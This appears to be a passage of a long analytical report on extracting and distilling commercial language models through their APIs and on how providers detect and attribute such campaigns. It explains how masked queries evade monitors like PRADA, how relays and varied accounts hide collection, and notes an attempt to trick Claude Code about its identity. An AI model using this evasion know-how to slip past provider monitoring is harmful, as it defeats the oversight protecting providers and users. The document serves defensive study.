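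Her method counts as covert learning if it is complete and private. Completeness means that she very probably ends up with a model close to the best one of the type she was looking for. Privacy means that an efficient program that has only random examples, and doesn't know what she is after, can fake a record of her queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one. A program or observer is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Such an observer therefore learns nothing from watching her beyond what random examples would have shown.

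The guarantee assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard to solve. Someone picks a secret string of bits and publishes many random strings. With each, they state whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in common with the secret, but they deliberately get some of these statements wrong. Simple algebra would reveal the secret if every statement were correct, but with the errors, nobody knows an efficient way to find the secret or to tell the statements from coin flips. LPN is the binary counterpart of learning with errors, the assumption behind much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

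#### How a mask works

The learner hides each real query $q$ behind a mask. She adds up a secret selection $s$ of random queries $X$ that she has also sent, flips a few bits at random ($e$), and sends the result:

$$\hat{q} = Xs \oplus e \oplus q$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means addition bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. For example, suppose a model takes the states of four switches as input and returns 1 if an odd number of the relevant ones, switches 1 and 3, are on. The learner doesn't know which switches are relevant. She wants to test switch 1 alone, so her real query is 1000.

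1. She sends several random queries, including 0110 and 1101. The model returns 1 for both.
2. She adds these two, which gives 1011, and flips the last bit at random. The mask is 1010.
3. She adds the mask to her real query and sends the result, 0010. The model returns 1.
4. She adds the three answers. Their sum is odd, so switch 1 is relevant.

This works because the model's answers add up in the same way as the queries. The flipped bit didn't change the result because switch 4 doesn't affect the model's answer. A flip at switch 1 or 3 would have given the wrong result, so she repeats the test with fresh masks and takes the majority result. With four switches, an observer could try every possible mask. With enough switches, telling masked queries from random ones would require solving LPN.

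Canetti and Karchmer proved that this works for switch-type models, even when the model's answers contain some errors. They extended it to polynomial-size decision trees, under the stronger assumption that LPN resists even sub-exponential-time algorithms. They also noted that monitors such as PRADA can't recognise a covert learner's queries, because a monitor that runs on a provider's servers is an efficient observer.

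#### Karchmer's theorem

Karchmer developed this remark into a general result in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defence only watches queries and decides whether to serve them. In the paper, such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches and stops those who try to extract the model. Karchmer proves that, if the stronger LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound for models that polynomial-size decision trees can compute.

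The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a defence served honest customers, who send random inputs, but stopped a covert learner, who sends masked queries. Anyone could then use the defence to distinguish masked queries from random ones, which no efficient program can do if LPN is hard. So a defence that serves honest customers must also serve the covert learner. The attacker doesn't need to know how the defence works or adapt any queries to it.

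This goes further than the statistical limit. Someone with unlimited computing time could tell a covert learner's stream from an honest one by searching for the masks, so the total variation distance between the two may be close to 1. A detector with realistic computing limits would still do no better than chance.

Holmgren and Jawale (2023), in *Locally Covert Learning*, spread the queries over several servers and hide their purpose from anyone who doesn't have every server's records. This loosely resembles a campaign that uses the same model through several cloud companies. But the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of servers, so the method is practical with only a few servers. Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Quantum Learning*, extend the framework to quantum data.

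#### Why this says little about language models

Nobody has shown that a small decision tree can do what a language model does, so the theorem doesn't apply to Claude or GPT. The disguise would also fail in practice, because masked queries look like random strings of bits rather than the sentences honest customers write. Karchmer extended the attack to some other kinds of input, but only where the parts of an input vary independently of one another, which words in a sentence don't. The extension also covers only functions that depend on very few of those parts.

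The theorem also concerns queries alone. It doesn't prevent a provider from noticing that 40 accounts share a bank card.

In one respect, distillation is easier to hide than the theory suggests. Canetti and Karchmer call covert learning trivial when random examples are enough to learn the function, because the learner can send random queries and has nothing to disguise. Language models seem closer to this case, since a few thousand ordinary school maths problems can improve a small one. Anthropic reports from its own research, without giving figures, that distillation can contribute to dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. If this is right, a filter for sensitive subjects would miss some of the collection that matters most.

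### When real users write the prompts

In relayed traffic, $P$ and $Q$ are nearly identical, because the people whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on to Claude were trying to get their own work done, as Claude's direct customers are. The two groups still differ somewhat, for instance in where they live. One of Moonshot's users, whom Anthropic believes to be affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Most of the relay's accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, so such a request could have looked out of place.

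That mismatch would suggest that someone is getting around Anthropic's ban on access from China. It wouldn't show that anyone is keeping the replies for training, because an ordinary reseller's customers produce the same mismatch. Location is also an unreliable sign. Many of the conversations that the Chinese labs fed to Claude came from users of routing services popular in the United States and Europe, and were in at least a dozen languages.

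When extraction uses bought transcripts like SenseTime's, the provider can't detect it from API traffic at all. A user sends the same request whether or not an intermediary keeps a copy, so the total variation distance between the two cases is zero, however many queries the provider pools. To learn about the copying, the provider would need information from elsewhere, such as a vendor's advertisement or a former employee.

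#### What accounts add

A relay still has to hold accounts, and the statistical limit applies to everything a provider records, including sign-up and payment details. The evidence from both sources adds up:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{total}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{account}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{queries, given the account}}$$

In a hypothetical relay, each account sends 56 requests, the average in Moonshot's ten-day relay, with a divergence of 0.0001 per request. The text contributes 0.0056 in total, so the best possible detector using only the text would have an advantage of at most five percentage points. If 30% of the relay's accounts, but only 0.1% of honest ones, use payment cards from a particular batch, that trait contributes about 1.46, some 260 times as much as the text. A rule that flags the batch has an advantage of almost 30 points.

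Anthropic says it takes a similar approach, using metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts in proxy networks, and then trying to attribute the activity to an organisation instead of banning the accounts one at a time.

An operator can also shrink the account term by varying the cards, addresses and sign-up dates. But it has to pay for that variety with every new account, whereas a relay gets ordinary prompts from its users for free.

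### Is useful training data ever ordinary?

One could object that all this applies only to a collector who accepts whatever people happen to ask. Good training data is hard and varied, while ordinary use includes a lot of small talk and repetition. A collector therefore has to select queries, and that selection should be visible in the traffic.

The image experiments support the first half of this argument. When Atli and colleagues copied the other four classifiers using only pictures of retinas, the copies were between 3.9% and 41.9% accurate. Even the ImageNet photographs left gaps. The classifier for animals and vehicles labelled few of these photographs as horses, and its copy recognised only 79% of horses, compared with 96% for the original. A collector who doesn't choose inputs can end up with a student that performs poorly on whatever those inputs rarely include.

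The statistics support the second half, at least on paper. If a relay forwards only a fraction $f$ of ordinary requests and always drops the same kinds, the divergence per request is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{1}{f}$$

Dropping a tenth of the requests gives 0.105, about a thousand times the value in the earlier examples. Suppose that a tenth of ordinary requests are small talk and the relay drops them all. A provider that flagged every account with no small talk in 56 requests would catch the whole relay and wrongly flag only 0.3% of honest accounts. To stay at 0.0001, the relay could drop only one request in 10,000.

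This calculation again assumes that all honest accounts send the same mix of requests, and here the result depends mostly on that assumption. An honest account that serves a coding tool sends no small talk either. DeepSeek's relayed requests came from users of coding tools, so its traffic was selective compared with that of all Claude's customers, but perhaps not compared with that of other accounts that run those tools. The provider has to make the second comparison, which may show little sign of selection.

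A relay can also wait until the answers arrive before choosing which exchanges to keep. It forwards every request and deletes the exchanges it doesn't want, so the provider receives the complete stream of ordinary requests. Moonshot, which kept at least some of its relayed exchanges, may have worked this way. A collector who sends prompts only to gather the answers pays ten times as much per useful answer if it keeps one in ten. A relay has to answer its users anyway, so its only extra cost is the difference between Claude's price and the cost of running its own model.

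Some useful training sets also look ordinary from the start. In Khilar's simulations, the MMD test often detected campaigns that used maths problems but almost never detected those that used Alpaca's everyday instructions. The objection therefore holds for a collector who wants one difficult skill, but is much weaker for one who wants a generally helpful assistant.

The case that extraction can be detected is most convincing for hidden reasoning, which no ordinary request returns in full. Moonshot and DeepSeek had real users' requests to work with but still needed separate sessions to recover the reasoning, and Anthropic could look for signs of extraction in the content of those sessions.

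A provider that withholds its model's reasoning forces collectors to choose between less valuable data and requests that stand out. It's unclear how much they lose by staying inconspicuous, because Anthropic doesn't report how much Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models gained from the relayed answers alone.

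## How can extraction be told apart from heavy legitimate use?

Providers forbid customers from using replies to train a competing model, but that training happens on the customer's own computers, perhaps months after the last request. A provider can see that someone has asked for 100,000 worked solutions in a fixed format, but not whether the solutions went into a training run, a product test or a textbook. Traffic is therefore evidence of a customer's purpose, but not proof, and several kinds of honest customer produce much the same traffic as one collecting replies to train a competing model.

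### What the customer agreed to

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict training on their models' outputs, in slightly different ways. OpenAI's business terms in 2025 barred customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, with two exceptions. Customers could train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they did not share those models, and they could fine-tune models that OpenAI itself offers. Anthropic's commercial terms from the same period barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product, expressly including training competing models, and from reselling access without approval. Google's terms for the Gemini API barred customers from using the service to develop competing models and from trying to extract or replicate the underlying model.

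Some providers offer distillation as a product. In October 2024, OpenAI introduced a tool that saved a large model's replies and used them to fine-tune a smaller OpenAI model. Amazon soon offered something similar for Claude models on its cloud. These services are easy to supervise because the same company delivers the replies and runs the training.

In other cases, permission can depend on facts the provider never sees. Suppose a retailer has a GPT model label 200,000 customer e-mails by topic and trains a small sorting model on the labels. OpenAI's 2025 terms allowed this if the retailer used the sorter in-house, but the exception didn't apply if the retailer sold it. The requests are identical in both cases. The word "compete" is also vague, since a general-purpose model can do so many jobs that almost any other language model competes with it at something.

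LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees that distillation often violates a provider's terms of service, but warns that "theft" has no limits if it covers every such violation. It considers false identities and other ways around access limits the more serious legal question, because they could support a claim under US computer-fraud law. This helps providers, whose own records contain evidence of false identities but not of training runs.

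### Honest customers who resemble collectors

| Customer | What the traffic shares with a campaign | What could separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run | Thousands of varied tasks in one prompt template | Known test questions, sent again whenever a new model appears |
| Synthetic data for permitted training | Bulk production of examples, often with reasoning | A stated purpose, and subjects that fit the customer's business |
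| Model used as a grader | A fixed rubric and very short replies | Where the graded answers come from, and how the grades change |
| Fleet of coding agents | Heavy use of the newest model at all hours | Code that changes as the work progresses |
| Company serving many end users | One template, many subjects | A public product that matches the requests |
| Access aggregator | Many people's requests through one account | A contract, and a stable identifier for each user |
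| Academic study | Systematic variation, sometimes actual distillation | A named institution, a research plan and an end date |

Customers who run benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are probably the easiest to clear. Many test questions are public, so the provider can look for exact matches. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, has 1,319 test problems and 7,473 training problems. Someone who wants to measure Claude sends the test problems, but a collector should avoid them because training a student model on them would make its test score meaningless. An account that works through the training problems is therefore more suspicious than one that sends the entire test. This check doesn't help with benchmarks that companies keep private so that the questions don't end up in anyone's training data.

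Companies also use models as graders to check their own chatbots. Grading requests from reinforcement learning should differ in two ways. First, the student model answers each question several times, so the grader might receive 16 answers to one question, while a company testing a product is more likely to grade one answer per question. Second, the student's answers improve during training, so its average grade should climb over hours or days, while a product's average should jump when the company releases a new version. No provider has reported trying this comparison. It would also wrongly flag a company that uses reinforcement learning to improve a model it has permission to train.

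Legitimate coding agents can keep hundreds of copies of Claude busy day and night. In ordinary software work, accepted fixes change the code, so later requests start from a different version. A collector often wants many attempts at the same task from the same starting point, to keep those that succeed, so the provider can look for starting points that recur hundreds of times. Some software companies also run several attempts and choose the best, but few would pay for hundreds.

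It is hard to tell a company that serves end users from a relay by traffic alone, because real people write the requests in both cases. The difference is in the business, since a tutoring company uses Claude to help run a public product, while a relay like Moonshot's passes off Claude's answers as its own model's.

Aggregators can make their traffic easier to check by attaching an anonymous identifier for the end user to each request, which OpenAI and Anthropic both support. If an aggregator does this consistently, the provider can examine each user's traffic separately without learning any names. A dishonest reseller can make up identifiers, but if it uses a new one for every request, the provider will see thousands of users who each appear exactly once, which would also look odd.

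The last two cases are harder. Some academics train a student model on a commercial model's outputs to test how well imitation works. An insurer that generates 50,000 invented claims to train its own fraud classifier does everything a collector does except build a competing product. The insurer's narrow subject suggests legitimate use, but a data company that produces examples for many clients has no such focus.

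For these customers, the best way to find out is often to ask them. An honest company can usually name its product and explain within a day why it needs so many graded essays. A collector can lie, but its later traffic then has to match the story, and a false answer about identity or purpose gives the provider a stronger reason to act than a guess that the customer is training a model.

### Why most flags can be wrong

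Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 belong to campaigns, and a detector that catches 90% of those with a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 4,500 accounts, but it also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 legitimate ones. Only 31% of the flagged accounts belong to a campaign, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all accounts correctly.

The general formula for precision uses the share of accounts that belong to campaigns, $\pi$, the detection rate, $d$, and the false positive rate, $f$:

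$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags only 995 accounts, and its precision rises to 82%. But if campaigns hold 500 accounts instead of 5,000, precision falls to 4% at the higher false positive rate and 31% at the lower one. A detector's precision can therefore fall simply because bans have driven most campaigns away.

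The false positive rate can also be much higher among heavy users than the average suggests. Suppose 10,000 of the honest accounts are heavy automated users, and the detector flags half of them but only 0.5% of the other honest accounts. That makes 5,000 plus 4,925 false alarms, so the provider could truthfully report an overall false positive rate of about 1%. Even at 0.1%, all 995 false alarms could fall on heavy users, affecting about one in ten of them. The false positive rate among heavy users is therefore more useful to a business choosing a provider.

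#### Groups of accounts

Judging linked accounts together removes many random errors. If a detector flags 1% of honest accounts and 90% of campaign accounts, a group of 50 linked accounts will contain an average of 0.5 flagged accounts if it is honest and 45 if it belongs to a campaign. If the errors were independent, fewer than one honest group in ten billion would have ten or more flagged accounts.

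However, the errors are often not independent. Fifty keys at one company may all run the same software, so a detector that mistakes one key's traffic for extraction will probably make the same mistake about most of the others. The provider then finds 45 flags in one group and wrongly concludes that it has found a campaign. Grouping keys reduces the effect of random errors but makes systematic errors look more convincing, so the provider still needs other kinds of evidence, such as the company's product or its answers to questions.

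#### Checks in stages

Detection can run in two stages, with a second detector examining only what the first one flags. Anthropic uses this arrangement against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. Anthropic explains that the first classifier can produce more false positives because a flag leads to a closer look instead of a refusal.

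In the example with 1,000,000 accounts, a second stage might confirm 95% of the flagged campaign accounts and 5% of the flagged honest ones. That would leave the provider with 4,275 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones, a precision of 90%. Two detectors that use the same features would do worse, because the second would repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

Different responses also require different levels of certainty. If $b$ is the benefit of acting against a campaign account and $c$ the harm of doing the same to an honest customer, acting is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the account belongs to a campaign satisfies

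$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

Suppose banning an honest business does 20 times as much harm as banning a campaign account does good. The provider should then ban an account only when it is more than 95% sure that the account belongs to a campaign. If asking an honest business for more information does only a fifth as much harm as asking a campaign account does good, being 17% sure is enough to ask. At a precision of 31%, the provider should therefore ask flagged customers questions but not ban them.

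#### What human reviewers can add

Human reviewers can weigh things that a classifier wasn't trained on, such as whether a consultancy would plausibly ask about both hospitals and crops. But reviewing the first detector's 14,450 flagged accounts at 15 minutes each would take about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. The second stage cuts this to about 1,200 hours. Reviewing linked accounts as a single case saves much more time.

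Reviewers can also start with the most urgent cases. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for all kinds of misuse that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, a short instruction prompts Claude to state what kind of harm the conversation may involve, explain its assessment in one sentence and set a priority for human review. At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor found 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

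These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may be wrong. More importantly for distillation, each assessment covers only one conversation, which is rarely enough to reveal a campaign.

### What is known about mistakes

Nobody outside the providers can check how often they wrongly accuse customers of distillation. The only published false positive rate for such a defence appears to be Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1%, which the Tribune links to a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Honest customers rarely ask for hidden reasoning, so these attempts should be among the easier ones to distinguish from legitimate use. The figure doesn't show how often Anthropic's tools for finding coordinated accounts wrongly flag a large company's traffic as a campaign.

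Anthropic also publishes its total bans, for any reason, and the outcome of appeals. The table uses Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), its January 2026 edition, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
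| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals almost 25-fold. These totals don't show whether Anthropic made proportionally more mistakes as it banned more accounts or became more willing to reinstate people.

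The 42,000 reversals are 0.37% of the bans in that half-year, but the true share of wrongful bans is probably higher. Many people who lose a free account will open another or switch to a competitor instead of appealing. If only one in ten wrongly banned users appealed and won, the true share would be 3.7%. On the other hand, some reversals may be mistakes that let a bad customer back in.

None of this gives an error rate for distillation. Anthropic's listed reasons for bans include repeated violations of its usage policy, violations of its terms and account creation from an unsupported location, and the totals aren't broken down by reason. The totals are also more informative about precision than about the false positive rate, which can't be calculated without the number of honest accounts.

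A wrongful ban can affect far more people than the number of accounts banned. Suspending a company whose product runs on the API also cuts off that company's customers. In 2026, Claude customers reported that whole organisations had lost access. The published reports don't establish how many of these suspensions were mistakes, or whether a distillation detector caused any of them.

#### Decisions the customer can't see

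Customers can appeal only the decisions they know about. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safeguard that withheld some of the model's abilities, without notifying the user, when a classifier flagged a request as "frontier LLM development". Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, and Fortune (2026) reported that many AI researchers protested. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the line between such development and other AI research is blurry, if it exists at all, so the classifier could easily affect more people than intended.

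This invisible safeguard targeted frontier LLM development, though some press reports described it as a safeguard against distillation. According to the same essay, Anthropic already handled suspected distillation openly, by switching to an Opus model and telling the user. It soon promised to do the same for frontier LLM development. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation that invisible safeguards can be narrower and cause very few false positives, while visible ones need to be robust because users can probe them. Anthropic admitted it had made the wrong trade-off.

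The same conflict arises with any campaign detector. An honest customer flagged for a repeated template needs to know the reason to explain it, but a collector given the same reason learns what to change. A provider could tell customers which requests it flagged without revealing the rule, but a collector with thousands of accounts could still work out much of the rule by experiment.

### Were DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges distillation?

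The DeepSeek campaign was the smallest in Anthropic's February report and is the most open to an innocent explanation. *AI-assisted annotations*, a set of personal notes on the disclosures, points out that DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges but came first in the report, probably because its name carried the most political weight. With so few exchanges, DeepSeek may only have been comparing its models with Claude or using Claude to grade test answers.

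The volume fits that explanation well. Suppose a developer tests each version of its model on 500 questions and has Claude compare every answer with a reference answer twice, reversing their order the second time. Each version then takes 1,000 exchanges, so 150,000 exchanges would cover 150 versions. A developer that saves its model every few hours during training could easily test that many.

The same 150,000 exchanges are a modest number for reinforcement learning. If the student model writes 16 answers to each question and Claude grades each one separately, they cover about 9,400 questions. That would be enough for an experiment, but probably not for the main training of a large model. DeepSeek could also use the grades to train its own grader, which could then score millions of answers without Claude.

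The content of the requests is stronger evidence of distillation than their number. Anthropic describes requests for written-out reasoning and for harmless versions of political questions. A student model could learn from both kinds of output, but neither tests a model's ability. *AI-assisted annotations* also calls these techniques arguably more sophisticated than bulk collection.

A small collection of exchanges may still be useful. Gudibande and colleagues warned in 2023 that student models can copy a teacher's style without gaining its underlying ability, which is a reason to doubt what 150,000 general exchanges could achieve. But the GSM8K experiment with a very small model suggests that teaching one narrow skill can take far fewer.

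The coordination between accounts is harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer would need disguised access even to run an ordinary benchmark, though synchronised accounts with shared payment methods seem excessive for a few thousand test questions. The accounts are good evidence that DeepSeek evaded Anthropic's restrictions, but much weaker evidence of what it did with the replies.

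The reasoning and political requests were therefore more likely meant for training, while the grading could have served either purpose. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how the 150,000 exchanges divide between the three activities. If nearly all were grading, most of the case would depend on Anthropic's statement that Claude served as a reward model, and it hasn't published the prompts or grades needed to check this. DeepSeek's much larger traffic in July 2026 makes an innocent explanation for the earlier exchanges less plausible, but only as evidence of DeepSeek's general conduct.

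The distinction could affect more than whether an account is banned. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes that the US government put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on a list of companies that need a licence to buy American technology. The legal standard is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". Just Security calls this a relatively low threshold and says the documented record appears to meet it. If a provider misread grading requests as extraction, that mistake could contribute to sanctions without anyone proving that a model had been trained on the replies.

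### The privacy cost

Much of the evidence that can clear an honest customer is in the prompts, so a person or a program has to read them. If reviewers read 20 exchanges from each flagged account in the example with 1,000,000 accounts, they would read 199,000 exchanges from honest customers at a false positive rate of 1%. At 0.1%, they would read about 20,000, so a lower false positive rate protects customers' privacy as well as their access.

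Reviewers often see the words of people who are not the provider's customers, such as pupils using a tutoring app or patients whose letters a clinic is summarising. Users of a relay have even less reason to expect their words to be read. Moonshot's users never agreed to Anthropic's terms, but Anthropic read some of their requests and published descriptions of them. Anthropic had a serious reason in the case it linked to the Chinese military, but finding that request meant monitoring ordinary people's requests too.

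Automated monitoring reduces how much traffic people read, but not how much software scans. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic worldwide and that users don't see the results. Anthropic says the system collects no additional data, but the company may keep flagged conversations for investigation. A false positive can therefore keep an honest user's conversation on file longer.

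A provider can also look at the least private evidence first. Payment details and timing may be enough to clear an account. If they aren't, a reviewer can read only the fixed part of a prompt template, which is often enough to show what the customer wants, and skip the documents inserted into it, which are likely to contain most of the personal information. To check whether graded answers all concern one company's products, a program could report only the answers' subjects.

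Anthropic opened its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the system looks for misuse across many requests while the prompts and replies stay in customer-controlled storage. Anthropic receives only metadata, and the customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back.

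As under OpenAI's similar scheme, though, a collector would be reviewing its own campaign. To catch a collector, Anthropic would need evidence that the customer can't edit. For example, the monitoring software could send Anthropic MinHash signatures of prompt templates. Anthropic could compare these with signatures from known campaigns without receiving the text, but customers would have to trust Anthropic not to use the signatures to test for anything else. Like any comparison of wording, this would miss templates that had been thoroughly paraphrased.

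## How does a provider get from a cluster of accounts to a named company?

When Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of distilling Claude, it claims that certain accounts act together, that someone is using them to collect training data, and that DeepSeek directs the work. Shared payment cards and synchronised traffic support the first claim, and requests for written-out reasoning support the second. None of this evidence shows who directs the work, because the accounts may belong to a reseller and the collector could be any of the reseller's customers.

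The third claim also comes in degrees. An engineer may have used the accounts without telling anyone, a team may have had a budget for them, or the company's management may have ordered the collection. Or a contractor may have gathered the data and later sold it to the company. A provider can ban the accounts without knowing which of these happened, but a government that wants to punish the company needs to know.

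### The evidence from February

Anthropic attributed the three campaigns it reported in February using network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, sightings by other companies. It also compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with MiniMax's public product roadmap.

A network address is most useful when it belongs to a company's own offices. Operators usually connect through proxies, so an investigator may have to wait for someone to log in without one. Even then, an address registered to a company doesn't prove that the company was using it. Alibaba, for example, rents out cloud servers, so any of its cloud customers could be using an Alibaba address.

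Anthropic doesn't define "infrastructure", which usually covers servers, domain names and software configuration. Two labs that buy access from the same reseller would share much of this, and Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts that Alibaba was using.

#### Names in the metadata

Anthropic used metadata in all three cases. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It hasn't disclosed which details matched. A coding tool might, for example, have sent a user name or folder name that also appears on an engineer's public page.

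Such a match can correctly identify a person who had no part in the campaign. An engineer in China who wants Claude's help with ordinary programming may buy access from a reseller. If the engineer's name turns up in a pool of accounts also used for a campaign, that shows only that the engineer used the pool. To connect the engineer to the campaign, Anthropic would need to find the same identifying details in the requests that collected training data.

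The engineer might also have collected the data without the company's knowledge. At the earlier example's invented price of three cents an exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cost $4,500, which a researcher might spend without asking anyone. MiniMax's 13 million would cost $390,000, so an employee there is much less likely to have acted alone, unless they paid with stolen cards.

Someone could also plant the metadata, because the customer's software fills in much of it. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained similarly planted traces of a North Korean group, but the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. No sign of planted metadata has emerged in the distillation cases, but a lab could easily add a rival's name to its requests.

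US agencies found that operators more often remove such details, Help Net Security reports. Providers therefore tend to identify careless labs from metadata, and may never name a more careful one.

#### Timing and sightings by others

A campaign that ends shortly before a company releases a model may have supplied that model's training data. But Chinese labs release models often. Suppose ten labs each release one every 60 days, and an investigator counts a match if a campaign ends in the 14 days before a release. Any one lab has a 23% chance of matching by coincidence, and the chance that at least one of the ten matches is 93%. Timing is therefore nearly worthless for finding a suspect, though it can support a case against a company the investigator has already identified. Anthropic, for example, says it attributed the MiniMax campaign through metadata and infrastructure and confirmed the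 timing against MiniMax's roadmap.

Anthropic's partners reported seeing the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. These reports are stronger evidence if the partners identified the company independently. If Anthropic first gave a partner a list of suspicious addresses and the partner found them in its own logs, both may just have seen the same reseller.

#### Adding the evidence up

To judge a piece of evidence $E$ against company $A$, an investigator has to ask how often it would appear if another company were responsible:

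$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(E \mid A \text{ directs the campaign})}{P(E \mid \text{another company does})}$$

In an example with invented numbers, ten labs are equally likely to be responsible at first, so the odds for each are 1 to 9. A timing match has a 70% chance of appearing if the suspected lab is responsible and a 23% chance otherwise, so finding one roughly triples the odds and raises the probability to 25%. The name of one of the lab's employees then appears in the metadata. If this happens in 50% of the lab's own campaigns but only 0.5% of other labs' campaigns, the probability rises to 97%. If the lab's engineers often use resellers privately, the 0.5% might instead be 5%, which would lower the probability to 77%. The case therefore depends heavily on how common the innocent explanation is, which no provider has reported measuring.

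### Requests that few companies could have sent

Anthropic says Moonshot passed Kimi customers' requests on to Claude. Relayed traffic like this is stronger evidence of who directs a campaign, because only someone who controls Moonshot's servers can redirect requests made to its own service, and an employee acting alone would struggle to hide this from colleagues.

However, Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi models, so other companies can run them and sell access. A dishonest host with stolen Claude accounts could answer its Kimi customers with Claude and save the cost of running Kimi. Anthropic could rule this out by showing that the requests passed through Moonshot's servers, but it hasn't explained how it knows that they did. Similarly, the replayed sessions in the Xiaomi case came from users of Xiaomi's models, but many of those users had connected through outside routing services,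 which could also have kept copies.

Engineers can also reveal their employer while using Claude for their own work. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic couldn't have learned that motive from request counts, so someone probably wrote it in a prompt. Sessions like these, or those in which SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, may contain a company's file names, its training code and the collected answers, so they could support all three claims at once. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used such sessions to identify the labs.

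### How sure are the accusers?

| Accuser | Wording | Published basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "High confidence" that each campaign belonged to a specific lab | The kinds of evidence above, without the data |
| White House official, July 2026 | "We have information" about Moonshot | None |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Direct accusations against six companies | Lists of models and skills |
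| Anthropic, September 2026 | "High confidence" again | Mostly accounts of what each lab did |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A core cluster tied to "individuals associated with Moonshot AI" | None |

Anthropic doesn't define "high confidence". US intelligence analysts use the phrase to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, and state separately how likely the judgement is to be true. Anthropic may mean the same thing, or that its investigators feel sure. In February it gave more detail about how it identified the labs than it did in September, although the September accusations were much larger.

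In the September report, Anthropic is more tentative about some claims about intent, which are rarely possible to settle from traffic alone. It says the evidence "suggests" MiniMax set up its shell company's proxy service to harvest exchanges, and that Xiaomi "may have" launched a free trial for this purpose.

OpenAI claimed less. According to The Tribune, it was unsure whether all the operators came from a single actor, and it attributed only a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot, who could be employees, contractors or suppliers. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many of the users had links to Moonshot, so the core cluster could be a small part of the 15,000.

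Press reports can make a careful statement stronger. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, describes the same people as "working on behalf of" Moonshot. Johnson also notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI declined a request for more information "for security reasons".

OpenAI may have had evidence as good as Anthropic's and chosen narrower wording out of caution. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled the company's models, so OpenAI at least waited before naming anyone.

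### What the US agencies claim

In the "Attribution" section of their joint advisory of 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of high-volume distillation since at least late 2024, "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". In US intelligence writing, "likely" usually means a probability of 55% to 80%. The agencies apply the word to the government's knowledge, not to the accusation against the companies, and they don't claim that the government ordered the campaigns.

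For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the section lists the American models each company used and the skills it wanted, such as legal work or software engineering, but doesn't explain how the agencies know this. The agencies also write that the campaigns' scale and sophistication indicate that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development. That claim goes beyond attribution, because a company can collect a huge amount of data and still get most of its model's ability from something else.

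Some entries on the lists are odd. Besides GPT-5, which came out too late for the period the agencies give for DeepSeek, the lists include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, a model anyone can download and run without an OpenAI account. It also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, two names for the same Google model.

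The agencies may have copied the names from a company's internal software, where a menu might list every model the staff could call. Such a menu would be good evidence that the company had access to the models, but not that it trained on all of them. The agencies also seem to have drawn on MiniMax's prompts, since they say the company tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

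#### Did Moonshot distil Fable?

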